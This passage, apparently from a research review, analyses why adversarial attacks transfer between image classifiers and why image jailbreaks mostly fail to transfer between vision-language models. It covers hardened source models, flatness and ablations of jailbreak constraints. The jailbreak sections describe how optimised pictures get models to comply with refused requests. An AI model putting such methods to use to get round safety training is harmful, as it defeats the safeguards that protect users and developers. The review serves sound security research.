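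The next table compares this result with others from the same paper. The last column shows the share of remaining failures that averaging removed, because an attack that already succeeds 90% of the time has little room to improve.

| Source and target | Ordinary attack | Averaged attack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 to DenseNet (CIFAR-10) | 85.9% | 97.6% | 83% |
| VGG-13 to VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 90.6% | 96.4% | 62% |
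| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 50.1% | 80.6% | 61% |
| VGG-19 to ResNet-34 (ImageNet) | 27.6% | 60.7% | 46% |
| VGG-13 to ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 14.3% | 33.5% | 22% |
| LeNet to ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 30.8% | 31.7% | 1% |

Wu and colleagues blame LeNet's low accuracy. It labelled 76.9% of test images correctly, against 92.4% for ResNet-20 and 94.2% for DenseNet, so it had probably learned quite different boundaries between the classes. If so, an adversarial image can be well inside the region LeNet misclassifies but outside the region ResNet-20 misclassifies. Zheng and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, having found that flatness improved transfer once they had controlled the gap between source and target models.

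Averaging can still help when ordinary attacks transfer poorly. Ordinary attacks from VGG-13 fooled ResNet-152 less often than attacks from LeNet fooled ResNet-20, yet averaging more than doubled the success of the VGG-13 attacks. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different pictures and different caps. One possible explanation is that VGG-13 and ResNet-152 shared weaknesses that the fluctuations had hidden, while LeNet and ResNet-20 had few in common.

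Similarity between models can't fully explain transfer either, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer is not. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, an ordinary many-step attack transferred 58.7% of the time from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 but only 15.9% of the time in the other direction. Attacks built on VGG networks transferred poorly in their experiments, but *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 ImageNet models, found that such attacks transferred better than others. Both papers found much higher transfer within a family of networks than between families.

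### Making attacks flatter

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* rewarded flatness directly by adding a penalty for steep slopes in the loss near the attack. With Inception-v3 as the source, a basic many-step attack fooled Inception-v4 27.8% of the time without the penalty and 39.2% with it. Transfer to three other models rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Both versions fooled the source every time, so the penalty didn't improve transfer merely by making the attack work better on the source.

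Even this test changed two things, because the penalised version also measured the loss at a random point near the attack instead of at the attack itself. The noise experiments showed that sampling nearby points helps transfer. In a cleaner test, the paper measured the loss at the attack itself and used a nearby point only for the penalty. Average transfer to seven models rose by 5.3 points, or by 7.2 points when the attack used momentum. This is some of the best evidence for the causal claim, but the effect is much smaller than the headline gains from complete attack methods, which combine several techniques.

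The most striking correlations come from Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*. They used each of nine attacks to make adversarial versions of 100 images. They measured the sharpness of the loss around each adversarial image by how much the loss varied among random nearby points, and by the average slope from that image to those points. They then ranked the attacks by sharpness and by transfer. A rank correlation of −1 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

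On Inception-v3, the reported correlations are −1 for the variation in loss and −0.87 for the slope. On ResNet-50, they are −0.92 and −0.90. The printed values for the variation in loss give correlations of about −0.95 on Inception-v3 and −0.88 on ResNet-50, which are still strong.

They are much weaker evidence about cause. Nine attacks give only nine data points, however many images each attack uses, and the attacks differ in many ways. Some use momentum, some average over nearby points, and three, including Qiu and colleagues' own, explicitly aim for flat regions. Most of the attacks were also published because they transferred better than earlier ones, so any feature that became more common over time would tend to correlate with transfer.

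Computing effort is one such feature. The number of gradient calculations per image ranged from 10 to about 3,000, and the three attacks that used the fewest transferred worst. Across the nine attacks on Inception-v3, effort has a rank correlation of about 0.8 with transfer. This does not show that extra calculation makes an attack transfer regardless of what the attacker calculates.

Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. On Inception-v3, the variation in loss fell by only 4% between the sharpest attack and the flattest, while transfer rose from 48.5% to 92.1%. On ResNet-50, Qiu and colleagues' attack and an older one, reverse adversarial perturbation, had almost the same slope (0.063 and 0.065) but transferred 94.0% and 79.6% of the time. A third attack was more than five times as steep as reverse adversarial perturbation and transferred about as well.

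The ranking of attacks also changes with the target models. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried three flat-seeking attacks on a more varied set of six models, the gradient-penalty attack beat Qiu and colleagues' attack on every one. Reverse adversarial perturbation did best of the three on MobileNet, a convolutional network, succeeding 89.1% of the time, but worst on a vision transformer, at 23.7%.

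Comparing the same attack with and without one change avoids some of these problems. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) made this comparison for five attacks, adding a step meant to make the alteration less sensitive to small local changes. Local invariance, flatness and transfer rose in all five cases. This is more convincing than a ranking of unrelated methods, but because invariance and flatness rose together, it doesn't show which of them, if either, improved transfer.

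### Flatness and attack strength

Flatness is only a rough proxy for robustness to perturbation, which also depends on how high the loss is to begin with. Suppose a classifier makes a mistake whenever its loss is above 1. An attack with a loss of 1.2 that drops by at most 0.1 nearby stays above that threshold by at least 0.1. An attack with a loss of 5 that drops by up to 2 nearby stays above it by at least 2, even though its surroundings are much steeper. The second attack could therefore withstand a larger difference between the source and target models.

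Niu and colleagues argue that recent methods give up too much strength for flatness. They tested this by aiming the attacks at one particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any wrong label. On the source model, ResNet-50, the momentum attack succeeded 98.1% of the time, the gradient-penalty attack 49.5%, and reverse adversarial perturbation 26.4%. When any wrong label counted, all three succeeded at least 98% of the time, so the usual measure of success did not show the loss of strength.

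As a remedy, Niu and colleagues used the previous gradient to guide the choice of nearby points, rather than choosing them completely at random, so that the attack would reach regions that were both flat and high in loss. Compared with random sampling, success on ResNet-50 rose from 97.3% to 99.3%, and average transfer to the eight other models rose from 63.7% to 79.9%. Using the sum of all earlier gradients as the guide instead reduced transfer to 58.8%. Their plots of the loss suggest that the version guided by the previous gradient improved both height and flatness, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

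Niu and colleagues also tested the same attacks on five commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They built the attack images using three classifiers together, then asked the chatbots to classify them. The chatbots' average accuracy was 79.2% on clean images, 74.7% under the momentum attack, 56.8% under the gradient-penalty attack and 47.5% under the guided attack. These were image-recognition errors, not jailbreaks, but they show that the gains can carry over to models very different from the classifiers used to build the attacks.

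### Robustness to one change but not another

Wu and colleagues asked whether robustness to changes other than noise would also improve transfer. Later results suggest that it does, but that the improvement varies widely with the type of change. In Niu and colleagues' tests, the momentum attack succeeded 36.5% of the time, averaged over the source and the eight targets. An attack designed around shifted copies of the image averaged 40.8%, one using randomly resized copies 51.3%, and one using random noise about 67%. The attacks also differ in effort and other details, so the gaps don't measure the value of each change exactly. According to *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023), it was still unknown why simple transformations help.

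An attack made robust to one change may not even be robust to another. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, studied networks that label every pixel of a picture, for example as road or person. They used expectation over transformation to build attacks against one network, each designed to survive a particular change, and tested every attack under every change. The scores below measure the percentage overlap between the network's labelling and the correct one, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

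| Attack designed to survive | No change | JPEG | Blur | Colour shifts | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5 | 47.7 | 43.5 | 33.5 | 25.2 |
| JPEG compression | 11.6 | 19.7 | 31.6 | 39.9 | 50.0 |
| Blur | 14.4 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 49.3 |
| Colour shifts | 12.0 | 17.2 | 21.3 | 15.7 | 32.0 |
| Greyscale | 24.4 | 17.4 | 22.4 | 16.3 | 13.6 |

The attack designed for JPEG compression worked well on compressed images, but greyscale conversion weakened it far more than it weakened the ordinary attack. The attack designed for blur had the same problem. The attack optimised for greyscale worked under all four changes but was somewhat weaker on unchanged images.

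This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that robustness to noise carried over to rotation, blur and compression. The difference may be due to which image changes each study tested. Noise, blur and compression all disturb fine detail, so an attack that survives one has a good chance of surviving the others. Wu and colleagues did not test colour changes. An attack that avoids fine detail may rely more on colour, which greyscale conversion removes.

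Arnab and colleagues also compared gains in robustness with gains in transfer. They built one attack on a network processing the picture at full size, and another on the same network processing it at three sizes at once. When given only a half-size picture, the network kept 96.9% of its score on clean images under the full-size attack, but only 20.0% under the multi-size attack.

Training the attack on multiple image sizes made it much more robust to changes in size but only slightly improved transfer. On a different segmentation network, the ordinary attack left 80.3% of performance intact and the multi-size attack left 74.1%, while an attack built directly on that network left 26.4%. With a one-step attack, the multi-size version improved transfer by less than half a point. These were 2017 networks, and the many-step attack targeted the least likely label, which tends to transfer poorly.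 But each comparison used the same models and the same cap on the alteration.

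## Image experiments that build attacks on hardened models

Researchers have also kept the attack method fixed and changed the source model. If that model is hardened, the attacker has to find an image that fools it despite the hardening, much like someone attacking a company's protected model. In image research, these experiments come closest to addressing the worry about defences, but they vary the model rather than the attack's own robustness.

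Most of these experiments harden the source model by adversarial training. At each training step, the developers build attacks on the current model and train it to label the altered images correctly. Allowing larger alterations hardens the model more.

### Transfer rises and then falls

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared ten versions of ResNet-50. They measured hardening by the largest straight-line distance allowed in training between an original image and its altered copy. This limit ranged from 0, for an ordinary model, to 5. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs from different classes and picked a random wrong label for each. They ran the same attack on every version, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. An attack succeeded only if the target model gave the chosen wrong label.

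| Hardening of the source | Eight convolutional networks, average | Vision transformer (ViT) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Slightly hardening the source model made attacks more successful against every target. Against the eight convolutional networks, attacks succeeded less often when the source was hardened to 1 than to 0.1, and success kept falling with stronger hardening. Against two of them, DenseNet-121 and NASNet, a source hardened to 1 was worse than an ordinary one. Attacks on the transformers succeeded most often with somewhat more hardening. CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions rather than to assign ImageNet labels, was almost immune to attacks from the ordinary source.

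The best degree of hardening also depends on what the attacker optimises, so 0.1 is not always best, even for convolutional targets. The attack in the table raises the model's raw score for the chosen label. When Springer and colleagues instead used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, average success against the same eight networks was 12.8% with no hardening, 53.5% at 0.1 and 61.2% at 1.

This hardening is also very slight. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by the full 16/255 gives an alteration of length about 24, over 200 times what the model hardened to 0.1 was trained against. That model offered little protection against the attacks in this experiment, so its usefulness as a source of attacks can't come mainly from being hard to beat.

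Springer and colleagues rescored the same images, counting any wrong label as a success, and slight hardening helped again. But they had optimised those images to produce particular labels. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran separate attacks for the two goals, a particular label and any wrong label, using a ResNet-18 source on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 source on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The figures below are averages over four target models.

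| Pictures and cap | Any wrong label: ordinary source | Any wrong label: hardened source | Chosen label: ordinary source | Chosen label: hardened source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 55.2% | 57.0% | 21.6% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 81.1% | 86.9% | 46.1% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 93.8% | 96.8% | 63.7% | 78.2% |
| ImageNette, 4/255 | 11.3% | 16.6% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| ImageNette, 8/255 | 27.1% | 58.1% | 10.0% | 28.3% |
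| ImageNette, 16/255 | 59.1% | 97.1% | 33.3% | 89.1% |

The hardened source did better on average in every row, but the gain was small at the smallest cap. Against DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, using the hardened source lowered the success rate from 70.7% to 65.3% when any wrong label counted as a success. Small alterations may often fail to fool the hardened source, leaving little to transfer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that transfer rose and then fell as hardening increased, and that the peak depended on the images and the size of the attack.

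*Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes building attacks on slightly hardened models as an accepted way to make them produce a chosen label on other models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention a large study of attacks in realistic conditions that found no strong correlation between adversarial training and transfer. They consider its conclusion mistaken because a little hardening helps transfer and a lot hurts it. A correlation calculated across both slightly and heavily hardened models could easily be near zero.

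### Why strong hardening stops helping

Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with the two quantities in their lower bound on transfer, the smoothness of the source model and its gradient similarity to the target. They measured both at each degree of hardening. The first small amounts of hardening made the source much smoother before the improvement levelled off, while its gradients became steadily less like those of ordinary models. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity at first, but after that, further hardening only makes the gradients less similar.

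The researchers suspect that gradient similarity falls because a hardened model learns from unusual pictures. To test this, they trained source models with four common techniques that alter the training data for other reasons. All four reduced gradient similarity to some degree, and transfer usually fell. The most informative was label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of the correct label. It made the source models smoother, which should have helped transfer, but similarity and transfer both fell, so smoothness alone is not enough. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations capped at 16/255, the mildest label smoothing cut attack success against ResNet-50 from 92.8% to 59.9%.

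Springer and colleagues explain the pattern by the visual features each model uses. They altered one picture until the source model's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to a second, unrelated picture. Then they checked whether another model also responded similarly to the two pictures. On a scale where 1 means identical responses, the average similarity in a vision transformer was 0.066 with an ordinary source model, 0.206 with one hardened to 0.5, and 0.086 with one hardened to 5.

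They conclude that slightly hardened models use features that ordinary models share, while ordinary models have surprisingly few features in common with one another. They speculate that a strongly hardened model no longer uses many of the fragile features that ordinary models rely on, so an attack on it no longer alters those features. This fits the loss of gradient similarity, since small changes in a feature the model doesn't use should have little effect on its output.

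### A better source without adversarial training

If attacks transfer better because they had to beat a hardened model, a source model that never trained on attacks shouldn't produce the same gain. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) compared slight adversarial training with methods that look for regions where the training loss is flat with respect to the model's parameters, not its input. The table shows average success against ten target models, with perturbations capped at 4/255.

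| How they trained the source | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training to the end | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation over a large neighbourhood | 48.8% | 85.5% |

Attacks built on source models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation transferred about as well as those built on slightly hardened models on ImageNet, and far better on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that the method beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but usually did worse on ImageNette. Still, sharpness-aware minimisation gives an attacker much of the benefit of a hardened source without a defence to beat.

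Gubri and colleagues also tracked one source model through ordinary training. Developers usually reduce the size of the training steps partway through, and at those points sharpness dropped abruptly and transfer peaked. Sharpness then slowly rose again and transfer declined. This timing is weak evidence on its own, but training directly for flatness also improved transfer. Better accuracy on ordinary images can't explain that gain, because the large-neighbourhood version of the method lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 67.9%.

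Adversarial training also tends to leave models in flatter regions, so flatness may be part of the reason slight hardening works. Gubri and colleagues found evidence against a common explanation of why early stopping helps transfer, which is that models learn sturdy features first and fragile ones that transfer badly later. When they trained source models on pictures edited to contain mainly one kind of feature, transfer peaked partway through training for both kinds. This result doesn't directly test Springer and colleagues' account of adversarial training.

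Their results also measure the effects of a flat source and a flat attack separately. On ImageNet, a basic attack built on the ordinary source succeeded 17.8% of the time, and reverse adversarial perturbation, which looks for a flat attack, succeeded 26.2% of the time. With the flat source, the basic attack succeeded 48.8% of the time and reverse adversarial perturbation 56.2%. Changing the source therefore added about 30 percentage points with either attack, while making the attack flatter added about 8 with either source. In this experiment at least, the choice of source mattered much more than the robustness built into the attack.

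### When the target is hardened too

Transfer to ordinary targets falls once the source model is more than slightly hardened. Springer and colleagues also tested their attacks on models hardened against perturbations of size up to 3. Attacks built on the ordinary source didn't transfer to these models, but success rose substantially as the source was hardened more strongly.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks built on adversarially trained source models reduced target models' accuracy more than attacks built on ordinary ones, especially when the targets were also adversarially trained. It warns that widespread adversarial training could give attackers unusually good source models, and calls this an "ecosystem level concern".

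One reason may be that adversarial training makes different models more alike. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) examined models' invariances, the changes to a picture that leave a model's internal response the same. Among ordinary models, ResNets had many invariances in common. After adversarial training, even ResNet and VGG networks largely shared the same invariances. Ordinary and hardened models had fewer in common, which again fits the fall in transfer from strongly hardened sources to ordinary targets.

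Similar problems can affect defences that leave the classifier unchanged, such as purifiers, which are programs meant to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that an attack on one purifier or hardened model tends to transfer to others of the same family, and suggests that members of a family remain sensitive to the same regions of the image.

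The same paper warns that the usual test, which counts any wrong label and sets the cap at 16/255, can overestimate transfer, partly because the attack distorts the image so much. *Defense That Attacks* also used a large cap. The general pattern is still credible because Springer and colleagues found it when the attack had to produce a particular label, which distortion alone rarely does.

The model that is hardest to attack is not necessarily the best source for building attacks that transfer, even when the targets are hardened. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they withstood a strong direct attack. It then built nine kinds of attack on models from different parts of the ranking and tested them on the other defended models. Its later analysis used the median model as the default source.

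### Do attacks overfit to a defence?

Wiyatno and colleagues took the opposite view in their 2019 review, writing that attacks strong enough to beat a well-defended model transfer less and may have "overfitted" to that model. If this were true, one company's defence would also help protect other companies, because the attacks that got through it would be less likely to work on their models.

The review attributes the finding to Kurakin and colleagues, whose *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* contains two separate experiments. In the first, they hardened an Inception v3 classifier against one-step attacks. Under such attacks at the largest cap, its accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary model. Hardening barely helped against the many-step attack that aims at the least likely label, with accuracy of 1.5% compared with 0.7%. In the second experiment, they measured transfer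 between four ordinary models, and this many-step attack transferred least.

Many-step attacks, the kind that beat the hardened model, transferred badly between ordinary models. Kurakin and colleagues did not test whether images built on a hardened model transferred to other models. They suggested only that many-step attacks might overfit to "specific network parameters", and said they had not studied this further. The review turned this suggestion into a claim about overfitting to a defence.

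Later experiments built attacks on hardened models, and the results contradict the review's account. Attacks built on slightly hardened models transfer better than those built on ordinary models. Attacks built on strongly hardened models transfer worse to ordinary targets but better to other hardened ones. If these attacks overfit, they overfit to a type of training rather than to one model.

### Defences that combine many transformed copies

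Another kind of defence forces the attacker to fool several models at once. Each model is trained on images transformed in a different way and applies its own transformation to every new image. The models then make a joint decision. This is meant to make an attack on one model fail on the others.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, tested this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained one model on the original pictures and 14 others on pictures they had shifted, flipped or rotated. They then built an attack on one model, reversed that model's transformation, and tried the result on the others. The table shows how often attacks on the model trained on the original pictures also fooled the other 14.

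| Attack | Average transfer |
|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.53% |
| Many steps (PGD) | 65.88% |
| Smallest effective change (C&W) | 7.97% |
| Smallest effective change (DeepFool) | 2.31% |

The first two attacks transferred well even though each model was trained on the digits in a different position. Attacks built on one model with the many-step method reduced the whole group's accuracy to 32.64% on average. But all the models shared a design and were trained on the same digits, so this shows transfer only between similar models.

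The differences between attacks fit the claim that robustness and transfer are correlated. DeepFool stops as soon as the source model changes its answer, which leaves the image just inside the region where the model fails. A tiny further change could push it out again, so we would expect both low robustness and poor transfer. But the one-step and many-step attacks could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, and larger changes transfer better for reasons other than robustness. The experiment doesn't show whether robustness or the size of the change explains the difference in transfer.

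Liao and colleagues then designed attacks that combined alterations from all the members. Attacks based on C&W and DeepFool had done little harm when they targeted one member, but the combined versions reduced the group's accuracy to around 70% with C&W and 20% with DeepFool. An attacker therefore needed a more broadly effective attack against this defence, and could build one. The tests covered only one defence, so we don't know whether the broader attacks would also have worked better on unrelated models.

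Transformations that discard information, such as compression and filtering, gave somewhat more protection. Groups built on these transformations kept about 50% accuracy under the many-step attack, and adding more members made little difference.

### From hardened sources to deployed defences

A company that wants real protection would harden its model strongly, and attacks built on strongly hardened models transfer best to other hardened models. The image results therefore suggest that if company A's defence endangers company B, the danger is greatest when B uses a similar defence. If B's model is unprotected, an attack built on A's model may be less likely to work against it than one built on an ordinary model.

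The attacker also doesn't need company A to get a hardened model. Springer and colleagues downloaded hardened ImageNet models that other researchers had released, and an attacker could do the same or train one. A's defence adds to the risk only if it leads attackers to use hardened models when they otherwise would not have, or if A's model is better for building attacks than those already available.

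None of these experiments compared destruction rates for attacks built on ordinary and hardened models. Attacks built on a smoother model may well survive more changes to the input, but without that comparison the experiments can't show that this robustness makes them transfer. The experiments also set a fixed cap on how much an attack could alter the image. A real attacker might respond to a defence by altering the image more, which would tend to increase transfer whatever the source model.

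Adversarial training may not be the best analogy for defences that randomly alter the input. It changes the classifier's parameters, and therefore the gradients that an attacker follows, whereas adding noise to each picture leaves the parameters unchanged. An attacker who knows about the noise would average over many noisy copies, as Wu and colleagues did. This averaging improved transfer and made the gradients more similar to the target model's, while adversarial training makes them less similar. So a defence based on random noise could encourage transferable attacks even where strong adversarial training would not.

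## Image jailbreaks against vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Developers often build one by joining two existing models, an image encoder such as CLIP and a language model. The encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a small network called a connector, or adapter, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for text tokens. The language model then processes the image and text together. Early-fusion models have no separate connector because they convert images and text into a shared form from the start.

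An image jailbreak is a picture that gets a vision-language model to comply with a written request it would otherwise refuse. As with an adversarial image against a classifier, the attacker can follow the gradient and change pixels by tiny amounts, and the picture can produce vectors that match no token. But the goal is a harmful reply, as with a text jailbreak. If text jailbreaks behaved differently from adversarial images only because text is discrete, we would expect image jailbreaks to transfer about as well as adversarial images do.

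### Strong on the source, weak elsewhere

In 2024, image jailbreaks mostly didn't transfer between vision-language models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models, including 18 they had built. They designed each image to work with many harmful requests, and a language model judged whether the replies were both harmful and useful.

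Every image jailbroke its source model, whether or not that model's language model had been safety-trained. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the source. Building one image on eight models at once took about as many steps as building it on one, and the resulting image worked on all eight but didn't transfer to any model outside the group. A limit on how much the image could change can't explain the failure to transfer, because each pixel could take any value.

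The researchers then looked for easier cases, using near-copies of one source model. On the source model, the judge's score for harmful and useful replies was about 87.5%.

| How the target differed from the source | Score on the target |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, additional training data | 40–60%, up from about 15% without the attack |
| Same model, trained for three passes through the data instead of one | About 40%, up from about 30% |
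| Same starting weights, but with the connector trained alone first | No transfer |

Image jailbreaks optimized against eight near-identical models at once transferred strongly to a ninth, unless the ninth was the model whose connector had first been trained alone. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how image features enter the language model is critical for transfer.

They also suggest that the attacker has too much freedom. By their rough count, a 20-token suffix can take about 10<sup>100</sup> forms, and a picture of the size they used about 10<sup>2,000,000</sup>. With so many options, a search can easily find a picture that exploits the quirks of one model, or of eight. This can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on image classifiers often transfer despite having enormous freedom too. Even if each value can change by at most 16/255, a 224 by 224 colour image can take more than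 10<sup>200,000</sup> forms.

Some earlier work had reported more success. Schaeffer and colleagues examined a 2024 paper by Niu, Ren and colleagues, which counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success and gave no results for the same requests without the attack. When they sent one of that paper's example requests to the target model with no image, they got almost the same harmful reply. They also found that random sampling alone shifted success rates by about 10 percentage points, more than many of the differences the earlier paper reported.

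Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports that image jailbreaks also failed to transfer between early-fusion models, which don't use connectors.

### How sharp the attacks are

The flatness account would explain these failures if image jailbreaks were sharp. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) measured the loss around an image jailbreak built on LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a connector. The attacker's loss was close to zero at the image itself. Changing the pixels by 0.03 in the direction that weakened the attack raised the loss above 0.28, enough to undo the jailbreak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.03 is about 8 of 255 brightness levels, or a quarter of the change the attacker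 was allowed.

Lin and colleagues also kept the image fixed and changed the model's weights (its parameters). A change of 0.0002 was enough to make the attack fail. Unlike the pixel test, which measures perturbation robustness, this test crudely imitates transfer, since a target model has, at the least, different weights. Schaeffer and colleagues' training experiment is a more natural version of the weight test. Further training changed the source model's weights, and the jailbreak lost most of its effect.

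Both measurements fit the flatness account, but they don't yet show that sharpness causes the poor transfer. Lin and colleagues didn't apply the same measurement to adversarial images that do transfer between classifiers. Those images might be just as sharp, in which case sharpness wouldn't explain why image jailbreaks transfer less well. The threshold is also puzzling, because by the paper's formula, a loss of 0.28 still leaves about a 76% chance that the model begins its reply as the attacker wanted, unless the plotted loss is an average over several tokens.

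A test of whether flatness causes better transfer would make the attack flatter and change nothing else. Lin and colleagues propose an attack meant to reach flatter regions, but it also relies on different image features. On one set of requests, with up to 100 different images allowed per request, its average success rate on three other models with connectors was 75%, compared with 66% for an ordinary attack. With a single image, the averages were 41% and 38%. Even if flatness produced the whole improvement, its effect on a single attempt was only three percentage points.

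Their other measurements suggest where the fragility comes from. They mixed the model's internal response to a jailbreak image with its response to an ordinary picture. In a late layer of the model, the jailbreak still worked when the ordinary picture's share of the mixture was 40%. In an earlier layer, it failed when that share was 10% or more. The attack also relied increasingly on fine detail as the search went on, until removing a single band of fine detail was enough to break it.

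### Which changes undo an image jailbreak

An attack that relies on fine detail should be vulnerable to compression and blurring. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) found this vulnerability in an image jailbreak on Qwen-VL, another open model. The table shows the success rates it reported.

| Change to the image | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Mild random noise | 91% |
| Stronger random noise | 19% |
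| JPEG compression | 6% |
| Blur | 3–9% |
| Resizing to 90% | 10% |
| Cropping | 7–9% |

If we ignore randomness in the replies, compression must have stopped at least 93% of the working attacks, while mild noise stopped at most about 10%. Testing with only mild noise would have made this attack look very robust.

Attack images can also survive random noise despite the sharpness that Lin and colleagues measured, because a picture has so many pixel values that random noise almost never points in the direction that weakens the attack most. When they added random noise to their own attack images, with a maximum strength about four times the 0.03 used in the sharpness test, the success rate on one target stayed between 62% and 68%, compared with 64% without noise. These figures again allow up to 100 images per request, so they could hide many individual failures.

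Noise can also help the attacker. Wang and Zuo (2025) report in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* that Gaussian noise alone weakens the safety of many vision-language models. A jailbreak that still works after noise is added may therefore succeed partly because of the noise, so a fair test would also try an ordinary image with the same noise.

### Differences in how models represent images

A competing explanation says little about the attack's robustness. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation of the input. In their simplest example, a model turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and computes the score

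$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x).$$

A second model represents the same information differently, as $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, and uses the weights $Q^{T}w$. The two changes cancel, so both models give every input the same score, and any attack on the input transfers perfectly. But adding the same vector $\delta$ to both representations generally changes the scores by different amounts, $w\cdot\delta$ for the first model and $w\cdot Q\delta$ for the second.

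If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the strongest attack on the first model has an effect on the second that is, on average, about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the fraction is 1.2%. Suppose an attack pushes the first model's score ten times as far as necessary. It would be very robust on that model, surviving any disturbance that removed less than 90% of its effect, but it would almost never transfer to the second.

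Gupta and colleagues argue that pictures act like changes to the representation, because each connector converts them differently into its language model's internal form. This is partly an analogy, since two vision-language models receive the same pixels. If they responded identically to every picture, image jailbreaks would transfer perfectly, so the argument depends on their connectors treating unusual pictures differently.

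There is some evidence that they do. Gupta and colleagues compared models' responses to 100 ordinary images and found no pair with similar representations just after the connector. Attacks made directly on the representation at that point, bypassing the encoder and connector, did transfer. Similar attacks on text models' internal representations transferred between variants of one model, whose representations had a cosine similarity above 0.9, but mostly failed between independently developed models, where the similarity was below 0.05.

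This explanation fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that first training the connector alone prevented transfer between otherwise similar models. It is also compatible with the sharpness explanation. If connectors make the models very different, an attack may need to be far flatter than any existing image jailbreak to transfer, or flatness may not help at all. Gupta and colleagues tested only vision-language models with connectors, so they can only suggest that attacks on early-fusion models fail to transfer for a similar reason.

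### An ablation of image constraints

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, removing parts of their attack one at a time to see what each contributes. This comes closer to a causal test than the sharpness measurements do. Their attack constrains the image, partly to make it work under random changes, and uses a looser training objective that doesn't require one exact reply. They built it on Qwen2-VL and tested it on four other open models.

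One of the four targets, LLaVA-1.6, complied with about 92% of requests when it received the attack's text without any image, so its results are little evidence of the image's effect. The averages in the table cover only the other three targets. SafeBench and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests.

| Version of the attack | SafeBench: source | SafeBench: targets | AdvBench: source | AdvBench: targets |
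|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no image | 15.9% | 23.7% | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| Looser objective, no constraints | 89.8% | 41.4% | 63.3% | 13.1% |
| Constraints, ordinary objective | 72.4% | 45.8% | 57.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | 81.6% | 66.4% | 72.7% | 45.9% |

Without constraints, the image overfitted its source model. Adding constraints while keeping the looser objective raised transfer by 25 percentage points on SafeBench and 33 on AdvBench. On SafeBench, the attack also became less successful on the source model, so a stronger attack there can't explain the gain in transfer.

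This is good evidence that the constraints cause transfer, but besides making the image robust, they also make it smoother and limit its pixel values. Smoothing seems to matter less than the rest. For two of the targets, Cui and colleagues report average SafeBench success of 66% with only the smoothing penalty removed, compared with 69% for the full attack and 48% with no constraints. The random changes may account for much of the remaining gain. But the paper gives no destruction rates, so we don't know how much more robust the constrained images were, or whether the more robust ones transferred better.

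With the ordinary objective, the constraints made the loss so uneven that the search got stuck in poor solutions, and success fell even on the source model. Requiring an image to work under many random changes therefore didn't produce a smooth loss, although the flatness account tends to treat robustness and smoothness as versions of the same property. The looser objective smoothed the loss, and combining it with the constraints gave much higher transfer than using either alone. If robustness does cause transfer here, it does so only when the attacker can also find a strong attack.

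Attacks generally transferred better from larger source models and to smaller targets. Attacks built on LLaVA-1.6 transferred less well, which Cui and colleagues attribute to that model's weak safety training. If a model already complies with most requests, an image built on it may not need to overcome much refusal.

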